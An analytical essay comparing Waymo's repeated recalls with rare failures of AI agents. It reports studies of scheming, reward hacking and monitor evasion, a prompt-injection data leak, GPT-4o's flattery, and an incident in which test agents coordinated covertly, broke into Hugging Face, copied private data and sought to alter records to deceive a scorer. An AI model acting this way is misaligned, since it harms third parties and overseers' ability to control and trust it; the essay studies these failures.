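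These statements are compatible. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks, when the fleet drove roughly 2 million miles a week, or about 18 million in all. In the year after the correction, the fleet probably drove about 150 million miles. If the rate per mile had not changed, there would have been about eight times as many incidents after the correction as during those nine weeks. The rate could therefore have fallen a lot even though most of the incidents came after the correction. Those later incidents still show that the correction did not end the problem. Waymo's lack of citations is weaker evidence than it sounds, because schools close for much of the summer and police can cite a car only if somebody catches the violation.

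### Flooded roads

The flooding recall began with a single event on April 20, 2026, when an empty Waymo car in San Antonio came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the software detected water that might be too deep to cross, and the car slowed down but kept going. Engadget's *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways* adds that the flood swept the car away. Four days later, Waymo decided to recall 3,791 cars.

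On the day of the event, Waymo restricted where and when its cars could drive, using weather controls and map changes. According to the filing, this was an interim remedy and Waymo was still developing the final one. In the meantime, a car that reached deep water on a fast road could presumably still slow down and drive into it. The restriction only made such encounters less likely, and it depended on Waymo knowing which roads were about to flood.

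The April restrictions did not solve the problem. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas in May because its cars were entering flooded streets. The restrictions covered higher-speed roads, so they would not have applied to ordinary city streets. The recall had also defined the defect as occurring on higher-speed roads, although water can be just as deep on slower ones.

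### Freeway construction zones

Waymo issued two recalls in five months over freeway problems. The table's dates up to June come from NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). The count of closed-lane incidents in the autumn comes from Waymo's November filing, as reported by Rivers, and the dates of the two early November incidents come from Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (2026).

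| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| April 11 and 19 | Six incidents in Phoenix, in which cars drive past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones |
| From April 20 | Waymo reviews these incidents and restricts freeway driving until it has added safeguards |
| May 18 | Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drive between cones into closed lanes |
| May 19 | Waymo restricts freeway driving again |
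| June 8 | Waymo decides to recall 3,871 cars |
| June 16 to 29 | Corrected software reaches the fleet |
| June 25 | Waymo begins to return to freeways |
| October 1 to November 6 | Eight closed-lane incidents, apparently including three cars near Burlingame on November 5 |
| November 6 | A car tries to pass highway patrol vehicles that are holding back traffic on Interstate 280 |
| November 9 | Three more closed-lane incidents |
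| November 11 | California bars Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways |
| November 19 | Waymo files a recall covering all 4,488 cars |

Press accounts disagree mainly about when Waymo returned to freeways. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026) puts the return in July, and Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026) reports that it started in Phoenix on July 29. But Waymo gave the June 25 date in a filing it submitted on July 2, so some freeway driving must have resumed before July. The later dates may refer to rides for the public.

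The June filing lists two possible causes, either or both of which could apply. The software might fail to recognise the construction zone, or it might prioritise avoiding other freeway hazards too heavily. The remedy addressed both, and also made the cars slow down when they detected that they might be in a construction zone. Waymo also changed its operations to help keep cars out of planned zones, and gave remote helpers more ability to assist a car that entered one anyway.

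California's order covered Waymo's commercial permit and its permit to test without a driver. It has no end date and became public only on November 17. According to ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026), the DMV said the Burlingame incident happened "despite prior restrictions and corrective actions". Waymo then stopped freeway driving in its other markets. It had no software remedy when it filed the November recall, so the interim remedy was to stay off freeways.

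Waymo filed the recall over police hand signals the same day. The fix had already reached the whole fleet by November 6, almost six months after the May crash in which a car lost sight of an officer and drove on.

The filings list 13 freeway incidents in the 38 days from April 11 to May 18, before the June correction, and 11 in the 40 days from October 1 to November 9, after it. Waymo restricted freeway driving for part of the spring period, and by autumn its fleet was about 16% larger and served freeways in more cities. The rate per freeway mile was therefore probably lower in autumn, though Waymo doesn't publish the mileage needed to check. If the correction had worked as intended, the count should have fallen much further.

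The incidents also came in bursts, with five on one day in April, seven on one day in May and three on each of two days in November. Cars running identical software are likely to make the same mistake at the same set of cones, so one misread closure can trap several cars in a night. The 24 incidents are therefore weaker evidence than 24 independent ones would be.

Waymo says the encounters on Highway 101 involved no injuries or collisions. According to Potter, it called the episodes "largely isolated incidents" and pointed to 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. That record is strong evidence about Waymo's driving as a whole but much weaker evidence about its driving in closed lanes, which are a tiny share of the miles. By the rule of three, 24 incursions without a collision are compatible with a collision in as many as one in eight, even if all 24 were independent. People work on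 foot in these zones, so a collision there could easily be fatal.

### Competing explanations

Koopman argues that retraining a car on a known edge case may not work, and the filings help to explain why.

One likely reason is that the correction covered only the cause engineers had found, and the dangerous behaviour had others. Waymo's school bus correction stopped cars from moving off to avoid blocking a bus. NHTSA was investigating a wider range of behaviour, which its letter to Waymo said included passing a bus that was about to load passengers, was loading them or was finishing, and passing it at any time with the stop arm out. A car could do any of these for reasons unrelated to priority vehicles. In January 2026, for example, a remote helper in Austin wrongly told a car that a bus had no active signals, and no change to the car's yielding rules would have prevented that mistake.

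The June freeway remedy had a similar gap. It improved the cars' response to emergency vehicles when the software detected a possible construction zone. The patrol cars on Interstate 280 were holding traffic back to clear debris, so there may have been no cones or signs to trigger the improved response. In both situations, the patrol needed cars to stay behind the vehicles with flashing lights.

Another explanation is that engineers trade one behaviour for another. The school bus fault came from a feature meant to keep cars from blocking buses. The June filing describes cars that entered construction zones partly because they were avoiding something else. Both priorities are sensible, since a car that never moved for a bus would annoy its passengers and sometimes obstruct the bus, and a car that braked for every stray cone would risk being hit from behind on a freeway. But when engineers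 give one aim more weight, the others count for relatively less everywhere, including in situations the engineers weren't thinking about.

Changing a threshold can look like a repair. In a hypothetical example, a car meets 1,000 ambiguous sets of cones, of which 100 mark real closures. It enters 20 of the closed lanes and brakes needlessly at 30 of the harmless sets. Engineers then make the car more cautious, and it enters only five closed lanes but brakes needlessly at 150 harmless sets. A company that counts only closed-lane incidents will see a 75% improvement. If drivers behind the cars start running into them, the company will be under pressure to make the cars less cautious, and the closed-lane incidents will return. To prevent this, engineers have to make the software better at telling real closures from harmless cones, which is harder than changing a threshold.

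Koopman offers a third explanation, end-to-end learning, which he labels as speculation. In this approach, one large network learns to drive from examples, instead of engineers writing separate parts for seeing, predicting and planning. If such a network learns a bad habit, engineers have no line of code to correct, so they have to guess which training examples will change the habit and then check that nothing else changed. The filings neither confirm nor rule out this explanation. Waymo describes the school bus fault in terms of a named feature and a change to a prediction method, which suggests a system with identifiable parts. Its engineers corrected that fault in only weeks, though the freeway fault has been harder to fix.

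Finally, the fleet grew, which explains some of the recurring news. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* reports that accidents involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled in a year, while their rate per million miles fell. But growth can offset only a modest improvement. If a correction removes 90% of a fault's rate and the fleet then doubles, incidents still fall by 80%. Growth of 16% can't explain why the number of freeway incidents was nearly the same in the autumn as in the spring.

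The first two explanations have the best support, because Waymo's filings describe a narrowly defined fault and competing priorities. These explanations also suggest a test that a company could run before it calls a fault repaired. Engineers would define the class of behaviour by what people outside the car see, such as "passes a bus with its arm out" or "enters a closed lane", and then test the new software on cases with causes other than the one they found. Waymo validated its school bus correction before releasing it, but a test of this kind might have revealed the other causes of the same violation.

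### Training a failure out of a model

Developers of AI agents face the same problem. Suppose the company behind the office agent learns that the agent deleted files after the manager's order dropped out of the condensed conversation. The company could make the condensing step always keep sentences containing "don't delete". That would fix the case it saw but miss a manager who writes "leave the drive alone until Tuesday". The company could instead train the model on thousands of conversations in which a user withdraws permission, hoping that it learns to respect the withdrawal however the user words it. Experiments from 2025 have had mixed results on whether such training fixes the whole class of failures.

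The most encouraging result comes from *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception. The researchers set out to reduce covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding relevant information from the user. They trained two OpenAI reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, to work through written rules against such behaviour before acting, then tested them in 26 kinds of situation unlike those used in training. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. A fall of about thirtyfold on unfamiliar tests is good evidence that the models learned more than the specific examples they were trained on.

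The remaining 0.3% to 0.4% still included serious cases, and because the tests were built to tempt the models, these figures don't estimate the rate in ordinary work. The trained models also wrote more often that they might be in a test, and the researchers found that awareness of being tested reduced covert actions. Part of the improvement may therefore disappear in real use, and nobody can yet say how much.

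Training can also fix a behaviour in one setting and leave it in another. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, 2025), Anthropic researchers gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real coding exercises where cheating was possible. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to misbehave in ways nobody had trained. When asked to work on code for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time.

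The researchers then applied ordinary safety training, in which the model learns to give answers that people prefer, using prompts that looked like chat conversations. Afterward, the model behaved well on chat-like questions but kept misbehaving on agent tasks. The training had, in effect, taught it to behave well only in settings like the ones it was trained on, much as a correction for construction zones may leave a car's driving elsewhere unchanged. A developer who tested the model only in conversation would have concluded that the problem was fully fixed.

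The study found several measures that helped. One was more varied safety training, which supports the idea of training on a whole class of failures instead of a few instances. Another was telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in these exercises. The model still cheated, but its other misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%, probably because a model that cheats with permission doesn't learn to see itself as one that breaks rules.

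Training can also hide a failure from the people looking for it. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) describes a model that cheated on coding tasks, for instance by making a program quit before its tests ran. The model wrote out its reasoning before acting, and often stated that it planned to cheat. A second model that read this reasoning caught 95% of the cheating, while one that saw only the actions caught 60%.

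The researchers then penalised the first model during training whenever the monitor found a plan to cheat in its reasoning. Because the penalty applied to the stated plans, these largely disappeared, but much of the cheating continued with innocent-looking reasoning that the monitor passed. Baker and colleagues recommended that developers avoid strong training pressure on a model's written reasoning, even though this means tolerating some reasoning they would rather not see.

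All three experiments suggest that a developer should not judge a repair by the same signal used in training. If the company trained the office agent with a program that flags deletions made after the user forbade them, it should check the result another way, such as by having a person compare the shared drive before and after a sample of tasks. It should also keep some versions of the situation out of training, including ones where the user forbids sending, publishing or paying instead of deleting. If the agent improves only on deletions, the company has fixed one instance of the problem. If the program stops flagging deletions but the agent improves on none of the held-out versions, the company may have taught the agent to avoid being flagged.

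### One update for every copy

When a human driver learns to stay behind a police roadblock, only that driver improves, but when Waymo corrects its software, the correction goes to every car. Waymo updated its whole driverless fleet in 13 days in November 2025 and in 14 days in June 2026. A developer that hosts its own model can update it for millions of users within hours. Being able to correct every copy is the strongest reason to expect rare failures to become less common over time in either field.

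The same property makes a bad update more harmful. Waymo's school bus fault arrived with a release meant to improve prediction, and the whole fleet had it within weeks. Something similar happened with a language model in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. The update made the model flatter users and agree with them, sometimes when they described harmful plans. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had probably weakened the signal that limited flattery. OpenAI had released the update after good results in its standard tests and a trial with a small share of users, although some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off.

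Both mishaps came from a change that was reasonable in itself but upset a balance elsewhere. Tests of a repair are usually poor at catching this, because engineers know where to look for the old fault but not for a new one. Take again the fleet of agents that runs 20 million steps a day and deletes a shared folder once in 50 million steps. Engineers can replay the known failure and see in an afternoon whether the updated model still makes the mistake. Suppose the update stops the deletions but makes the agent send a file to the wrong person once in 10 million steps. Harmful events would rise from one every two and a half days to two a day, but a general test of 200,000 steps would have only a 2% chance of showing the new fault.

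A developer can reduce this risk by keeping the old version ready to restore and, after a release, watching for any overall change in complaints, interruptions and undone work, as well as for the fault the release was meant to fix. An update can also break arrangements that customers have built around the old behaviour. For example, if a customer has already instructed the agent to ask before every deletion and the new model does so by default, staff may get each question twice and start approving without reading.

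Rolling back an update stops it from doing more harm but doesn't undo the harm already done. When Waymo withdrew its cars from freeways, they immediately stopped entering closed lanes there. But if an agent spends a day after a bad update changing customer records, the records stay changed after the rollback, and the old version may treat the wrong entries as correct and build on them. The company needs a log of which version made each change so that it can find and undo that day's changes.

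## Are an agent's rare failures the same kind of thing as a car's?

Waymo's school bus fault and GPT-4o's flattery each arrived in an update that reached every copy of the system. Similarities like this have led some researchers to treat the two technologies as one problem. Missy Cummings, a George Mason University roboticist and former senior safety adviser at NHTSA, made that case in her 2023 IEEE Spectrum article *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*.

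According to Cummings, a language model guesses the next word and driving software guesses the next steering or braking input, both from patterns in their training data. When conditions no longer match that data, the system still produces a guess and cannot tell whether it is good enough to act on. She calls this a lack of judgement under uncertainty. In June 2022, for example, a Cruise robotaxi began a left turn on a path that would have worked. Halfway through, its software guessed that an oncoming car was about to turn, although that car was going too fast to do so. The robotaxi braked in the middle of the intersection, and the other car hit it.

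### How her conclusions have held up

Cummings drew five conclusions from the driving record. In the slides *Deploying AI*, she presents them as lessons for any algorithm that makes decisions.

One of Cummings's points is that automation replaces drivers' errors with errors by the people who write the software. Waymo's school bus fault fits this well. But she also used the point to doubt that driverless cars would be safer, and Waymo's injury record since then is evidence against that doubt. She wrote that self-driving cars seemed to have about twice as many rear-end collisions as human drivers. Teoh and colleagues later found that Waymo's cars were rear-ended 40% less often than human-driven cars. Her figure covered the whole industry, and reports of light contacts may have inflated it.

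She also concluded that failures would be hard to predict, citing phantom braking, in which a car brakes hard for no visible reason. Within months, a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian, a failure the company's staff had not thought worth planning for.

Cummings's warning about maintenance is that systems fall out of date. In March 2023, a Cruise car hit the back of an articulated bus because its software had estimated the bus's position from the shape of an ordinary bus and rejected correct laser readings. A language model has similar trouble with anything too new to appear often in its training data, though an agent with a browser can look such things up. Cummings put less weight on the danger that maintenance itself introduces faults, as it did with the school buses.

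The best supported of the five is that AI causes system-level problems. Her example was a group of 20 Cruise cars that lost contact with their operations centre and jammed a street. In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2026), she pointed to the San Francisco power cut, when Waymo's cars stood waiting for remote staff.

Her claim that statistical guessing cannot replace judgement needs the most revision for language models. *Prohibiting Generative AI in any Form of Weapon Control* (2025) cites research in which GPT-4, a model from 2023, planned successfully in only about 12% of attempts without substantial human help. By July 2026, OpenAI's agents were planning and carrying out complicated work over several days. The paper sorts reasoning into four levels: practised skill, following rules, planning when no rule fits, and expert judgement when there is no obvious solution and much is unknown. Agents have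 since become much better at planning, at least in computing, but the same events in July 2026 suggest that their judgement has improved less.

### Mistakes and unwanted goals

When a Waymo car enters a closed lane, it has misread the cones or given them too little weight. It isn't trying to get into the construction zone, and a concrete barrier across the lane would normally stop it. An agent in an unusual situation could make the same kind of mistake, but it could also take a series of effective steps towards a goal that nobody gave it, and if something blocked it, it might look for a way round.

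Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to measure which kind of failure dominates. They gave a model the same task at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the part of an agent's error that repeats from run to run, and variance is the part that changes. "Error-incoherence" is variance divided by total error. On a task with one test, scored 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, an agent that always fails has only bias, so its incoherence is zero. An agent that passes 99 runs in 100 has an average score of 0.99. Its squared bias is 0.01², or 0.0001, and its variance is 0.99 × 0.01, or 0.0099, so its incoherence is 99%.

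Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models on science questions, programming tasks and questions about safety. Incoherence rose as models reasoned for longer or took more actions, even across attempts at the same question. Larger models were more consistent on easy questions and more erratic on hard ones, though the second result was less clear. The researchers expect advanced AI to sometimes cause something like industrial accidents, and they consider steady pursuit of a wrong goal less likely.

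Their measure can't answer this question for rare failures, though. By the arithmetic above, a failure in one run out of 100 counts as 99% incoherent, even if the agent spent that run working skilfully towards a harmful end. A car that misreads the same cones every time would score zero for incoherence, although it isn't pursuing any goal. *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* similarly argues that the technical meaning of "incoherence" is far from the ordinary one. The link between long reasoning and incoherence may also arise simply because a long argument can make more of the wrong answers look plausible than a short one can.

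Hägele and colleagues note that their tasks had well-defined right answers, so the models had little chance to learn the wrong objective. They worry that consistent errors will come to dominate as models improve if developers reward something other than what they want.

Better evidence would come from changing the situation and running the agent again. If someone blocks the agent's route to a result and it finds another, it seems to be pursuing that result. The same is true if the behaviour stops once it no longer brings the agent closer to the result. A mistake should persist whether or not it is useful. Investigators can also read the agent's written reasoning, although training can make it misleading. An agent may also act differently if it recognises a test. The Decoder reports that METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, wants investigators to be able to do most of this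 after an incident. They would rerun the models in similar situations, read complete transcripts, search the training data for similar behaviour and, ideally, remove parts of that data to find out what caused the behaviour.

### The Hugging Face incident

The most complete record of agents working towards an unwanted goal comes from OpenAI. In July 2026, the company was testing how well several models could attack software, using ExploitGym, a set of exercises in which an agent has to use a given flaw in a program to obtain a hidden piece of text. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards for the tests, and it intended each agent to work alone without internet access.

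OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 exercises. Agents stuck on these began looking for ways to cheat. They found they could leave messages for one another in a shared service that OpenAI provided for installing software, and they reached the internet through the same service.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined what followed. Two of them work for METR and the third for Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. OpenAI had launched at least tens of thousands of agents, and about 1,200 of them used the message board. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files and assigned work to one another. On July 11 several hundred of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and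 datasets. In all, about 700 agents took part in the break-in. Most were copies of an unreleased research model, and roughly 5% were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use.

The agents already had the hidden text for their exercises, because they had worked out how the exercises generated it. But they had read a paper about ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the text. They hoped that Hugging Face's systems would contain clues about how to fool this check. OpenAI's version had no such check, so an agent could have handed in the text and received full marks.

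In an early, milder account of the incident, a Hugging Face employee told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously. Wijk and colleagues, who had access to about 1,300 transcripts, found that agents recognised the activity as out of scope and unethical but joined in anyway. At least 20% of the agents in their sample also showed clear interest in altering the records of their own actions, apparently to deceive the scorer rather than the staff. The two accounts are compatible because an agent can be careful about damage while knowing it lacks permission.

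By the tests above, much of this was pursuit. After an outage early in July, OpenAI rebuilt the shared service, which also erased an earlier message board. Agents had a new one within about a day of the tests restarting. One leading agent hoped that Hugging Face's systems were connected to the exercises. It seems to have lost interest when others found no connection, which suggests that its behaviour depended on the expected payoff.

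But the whole effort was based on a plain mistake. The agents spent days trying to defeat a check that did not exist, which is close to what Cummings means by poor judgement under uncertainty. USC Viterbi's *When Self-Driving Trucks Don't Know What They Don't Know* (2025), an account of a workshop on safety-critical systems such as driverless trucks, describes overconfidence as the big problem in those systems. A car that is wrongly confident about a lane drives into it, whereas these agents built a long and competent plan on their false belief about the scorer.

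The driving precedent is too mild here, because nobody had to design a freeway closure to withstand hundreds of Waymo cars looking for another way in. It is less clear how much it understates the risk in everyday work, since the agents in the incident had large budgets, often impossible tasks and reduced safeguards. In tests after the incident, OpenAI found that the software and standing instructions it uses for ChatGPT could reduce its models' tendency to break into infrastructure during these exercises more than a hundredfold. An office agent clearing duplicate files is still much more likely to misread its instructions than to scheme against them. The danger of scheming grows when an agent has a hard target, plenty of time and no acceptable way to report failure.

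The investigators' evidence also has limits. They spent six days at OpenAI, could not run the main model themselves, and did not examine how training produced the behaviour. They relied heavily on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, although that model had taken part in the attack. They caught those copies making errors a careful person would have avoided.

### When one failure leads to others

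Waymo's cars can fail together because they run the same software, and they get in each other's way when they stall. But a car that enters a closed lane doesn't persuade the next one to follow. The agents in July did something close to persuading each other. About 20% of those using the board were involved in the Hugging Face work until one agent confirmed a way in, and then the share rose above 90%.

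A simple model from the study of epidemics shows what this does to a failure count. Let R be the average number of further agents that each misbehaving agent draws in. If R is below 1, each spontaneous failure eventually produces

1 / (1 − R)

failures in all, counting itself. With R at 0.5 the total is 2, and with R at 0.9 it is 10. If R is above 1, the behaviour can spread until it runs out of agents to reach. Suppose that in a fleet of agents, one finds a way round an access limit every two and a half days and leaves a note about it where others can read it. With R at 0.9, the fleet would average four breaches a day. Tests that ran each agent alone would have shown none of this growth.

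Pooling also let the agents do things that Wijk and colleagues think few could have done alone. Some took risks that would probably ruin their own exercise in order to learn something useful to the rest. Others gave up their objections under pressure. OpenAI describes one agent that hesitated because it had no authority to run code on Hugging Face's systems. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated the message as permission.

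But some agents read the board, judged the activity unethical and left. One group rejected a proposal to email a dataset's owner, and OpenAI reports that some agents took destructive action to stop others from moving private data. Agents also coordinated poorly at times, interfering with each other's work and ignoring requests to pause.

A developer can keep agents apart far more easily than a car company can keep its cars off the same streets. Agents working for different customers normally have separate accounts, and messages between agents leave a record that software can search. OpenAI says the system it now uses to monitor agents' written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in, though it made that estimate knowing what had happened. Isolation can still fail, as OpenAI's sandbox did despite having been tested. Agents at work also share documents, inboxes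 and code, and can use any of these to leave each other messages. The driving precedent therefore understates the risk from agents that can read what other agents write, but it is about right for agents that really are separate.

### Inputs written to cause a failure

Someone who held up a false stop sign in the street to confuse robotaxis would affect only the cars that came past, and would appear on their cameras. An attacker can remotely send the same text to thousands of agents.

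The usual method is indirect prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material the agent will read, such as an email or a web page. A language model receives both the user's instructions and this material as text, and may follow instructions in either. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a flaw called EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can draw on a company's email and documents. A specially written email could make the assistant expose sensitive data without the user clicking on anything. Microsoft patched the flaw.

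Ordinary logs are almost useless for estimating how often an attacker can make an agent fail. Suppose an agent has processed 100 million ordinary emails without leaking a mailbox. By the rule of three, ordinary email probably causes a leak less than once in about 33 million messages. If an attacker then finds a wording that works 1% of the time and sends it to 100,000 inboxes, about 1,000 mailboxes will leak. The record was accurate, but it covered only email from people who weren't trying to cause a leak.

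An attacker can also keep trying. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 300 attempts succeeds is about 95%. If he can use the same product himself, he can find the best wording in private first. A fleet of cars meets rare situations in proportion to how often they occur, but an attacker deliberately looks for the worst one he can find.

The failure percentage from an automated auditor such as Petri is a poor guide to how often an agent will fail in ordinary work, but it is much closer to what the developer needs when an attacker is searching for the same weaknesses.

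Defenders have some advantages too, since they can search for bad wordings before release and protect every customer with one patch. They can also limit the damage without recognising the attack. For example, an agent that can only write to colleagues can't send a mailbox to a stranger. Qi and colleagues recommend such limits on permissions, along with filters on what the agent reads and checks on what it does. But attackers, unlike flooded roads, adapt to patches. The driving precedent greatly understates the problem for agents that read text from strangers. An agent that works only on a company's own records faces a problem closer to the driver's, as long as outsiders can't add to those records.

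### How far the harm spreads

In 2023 Cummings wrote that a language model might produce nonsense but "a self-driving car can kill you". She had made a similar point to the Carnegie Council in 2021, using the example of a thermostat. If it guesses wrong, its owner turns it up or down. By 2025 she had a more detailed scheme that places systems by how unpredictable they are and how likely a failure is to injure someone. Its high-risk region includes language models that transcribe medical conversations, with weapons controlled by generative AI at the extreme.

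A single car failure is usually worse than a single agent failure, because a crash can kill within a second, whereas most agent errors waste money or time. But a crash happens in one place, and the people involved know about it immediately, while an agent's error may repeat unnoticed. Suppose an agent picks up a wrong tax rate from a web page and issues 20 invoices a day. If the firm's accountant first checks them after 60 working days, 1,200 invoices will be wrong. If agents at 500 such firms used the same page, the total would be 600,000.

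The events at OpenAI show how long the source of a harm can stay unknown. In late May, an OpenAI team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet, but the company failed to act on several such signs, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Hugging Face announced the intrusion on July 16, and OpenAI connected it to its own agents four days later, on July 20. A robotaxi company learns sooner than that when one of its cars has been in a crash. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026) reports that OpenAI found out when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and learned that they had already been revoked.

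Whether the harm is reversible matters as much as how far it spreads. The firms can reissue their invoices, and a deleted folder may exist in a backup, but nobody can recall information once strangers have copied it. During the July incident, GPT-5.6 Sol agents copied private test data from Hugging Face into a public dataset, and deleting that dataset would not remove copies that people had already downloaded.

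The driving precedent therefore overstates the harm of a typical agent error and understates how many errors can accumulate before anyone notices. Developers who borrow the car industry's measures would benefit from also recording how long each error went undetected, which matters little for collisions.

### Time to stop and think

When a child ran into the path of a Waymo car in Santa Monica, the car had to act within moments. An agent preparing a contract can stop for an hour, reread its instructions or ask someone, and in most tasks this only causes delay. Many of the worst driving errors, such as when the robotaxi braked in the middle of a turn, happened because the car had to act before the uncertainty cleared up.

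An agent that has time to stop may not do so. OpenAI found that its agents rarely gave up, even on exercises that appeared impossible, and that those using more effort sometimes turned to riskier methods. It is now training models to report a broken task, ask for clarification or stop safely, and rewarding them when they do. Supervisors also have less time than the agents. OpenAI expects staff who receive its most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In the first three hours of the July message board, 53 agents posted nearly 1,200 messages, or about 200 every 30 minutes.

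The driving precedent is still too harsh for most office work, because a system with weak judgement does better when it can wait. Cummings's example of weapons is a fair exception, since an operator may have no time to examine what the software recommends.

### Checking work before it takes effect

Unlike a car changing lanes, an agent can have its work inspected before it takes effect, for example by writing a draft, running a program on test data or proposing a payment that waits for approval. Qi and colleagues describe checks before and after each action, with a way to reverse the action if the later check fails. OpenAI had not applied its automatic reviewer to the tests, but when it ran the reviewer on some of the July transcripts, it found that the reviewer would have flagged many of the dangerous actions.

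In the fleet where an agent deletes a shared folder every two and a half days, a reviewer that catches 90% of these deletions would stretch the gap between them to 25 days. If the reviewer is a similar model with the same blind spots, it might catch only 45%, and the gap would be about four and a half days. In the example of the manager's lost order, a reviewer that sees only the condensed conversation would approve the deletion, because the order forbidding it is missing.

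The self-driving precedent is too severe for agent work whose output a person or program can inspect, but about right for the small share of actions that take effect at once and can't be reversed.

### Running the task again

Cummings told Physics Today that a language model is unpredictable because it may answer the same question differently each time. This variation can also be useful, because disagreement among three runs of a task gives the developer a warning that a single run can't. If each run independently has a 10% chance of reaching the same wrong answer, a majority of three runs will be wrong 2.8% of the time, and a majority of five 0.9%.

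Hägele and colleagues tested the effect of averaging repeated answers from o4-mini to difficult science questions. They collected 320 answers to each question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, while bias stayed the same. Averaging therefore reduces errors that change from run to run but not consistent ones, so measuring the split between them is useful in practice, even though it provides little evidence about motive.

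If every run of the office agent starts from a summary of the conversation that omits the manager's order, all of them may delete the files and agree that this was correct. At least one run would have to start from the original messages to catch the error. Hägele and colleagues also note that an agent usually can't reset the world after acting in it, so the developer has to do the repeated runs on copies and carry out only the chosen result. A robotaxi company can rerun a scene in simulation afterwards, but not while its car is waiting at the intersection. The driving precedent therefore makes an agent's rare failures look harder to prevent than they are when the work is easy to copy.

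### Knowledge of unfamiliar situations

Driving software is trained mostly on driving data, which is probably why Koopman's early perception system could make mistakes with yellow clothing. A language model is trained on text about rainwear, floods and police roadblocks, among many other things. That text may cover situations missing from the model's training as an agent, which should give agents a better start with many edge cases.

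Cummings doubts that the knowledge is dependable. Her 2025 paper cites GPT-4's errors on driving questions about Australia, where it failed to account for driving on the left, and studies in which performance dropped on material unlike the training data. Much of this evidence is about older models. The agents of July 2026 found previously unreported software flaws, which is hard to describe as merely repeating familiar examples.

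But recognising a situation doesn't guarantee a good response to it. In Gu and colleagues' driving simulations, a language model's advice was of little use until the model could also order the car to stop. In the Hugging Face incident, agents wrote that what they were doing was probably unauthorised and continued. The driving precedent somewhat overstates the danger of unfamiliar situations for agents, since an agent is more likely than a car to recognise them. An office agent probably knows that a firm must keep its accounts for the tax authorities, but this will prevent it from deleting the files only if it first asks why the folder is there.

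## Does the slow arrival of driverless cars mean that dependable agents will be slow too?

In about 2014, Andrej Karpathy took a demonstration ride round Palo Alto in an early Waymo car. The drive was perfect, and he thought the technology was very close. Twelve years later Waymo has 4,488 cars, and California has barred them from its freeways. Karpathy drew a lesson for AI agents from this history in October 2025, when the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *AGI is still a decade away*, asked him why self-driving had taken so long. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is a loose term for a system that can do most mental work as well as people.)

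### The march of nines

Engineers often describe reliability by counting nines: 90% is one nine, 99% is two and 99.9% is three. Karpathy claims that each nine takes about the same amount of work. A demonstration that works 90% of the time has only one nine, and the product may need four or five. He called this a "march of nines" and thought Tesla had gained two or three in his five years there, though he wasn't sure of the number.

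If each further nine takes a time τ, the failure rate after a time t is

failure rate = 0.1 × 10^(−t/τ)

At the pace Karpathy remembers from Tesla, each added nine of reliability takes between 1.7 and 2.5 years (τ), so going from one nine to five would take roughly seven to ten years. Over that time, a fleet of agents that attempts 100,000 tasks a day would go from 10,000 failures a day to one.

Karpathy didn't do this calculation. When Patel asked why agents would need a decade, he listed abilities they lacked, such as remembering what someone had taught them, and said that after 15 years of watching predictions fail, "it just feels like a decade to me". He also gave no evidence that each nine takes the same amount of work. If the long tail is as heavy as Koopman fears, later nines should take more work than earlier ones, since each fix removes a smaller share of the remaining failures.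 The number of nines also depends on the unit. Waymo's injury crash rate amounts to six nines per mile, while an agent with three nines per step has less than one nine on a 200-step task.

Patel objected that self-driving teams spent years on basic perception and common sense, which a language model already has to some degree, so moving an agent to a new job might be more like moving a finished car to a new city. Karpathy questioned how much of that ability language models actually give developers. Patel also pointed out that another copy of a model costs far less than another car, and Karpathy agreed that software is vastly easier to change than anything physical.

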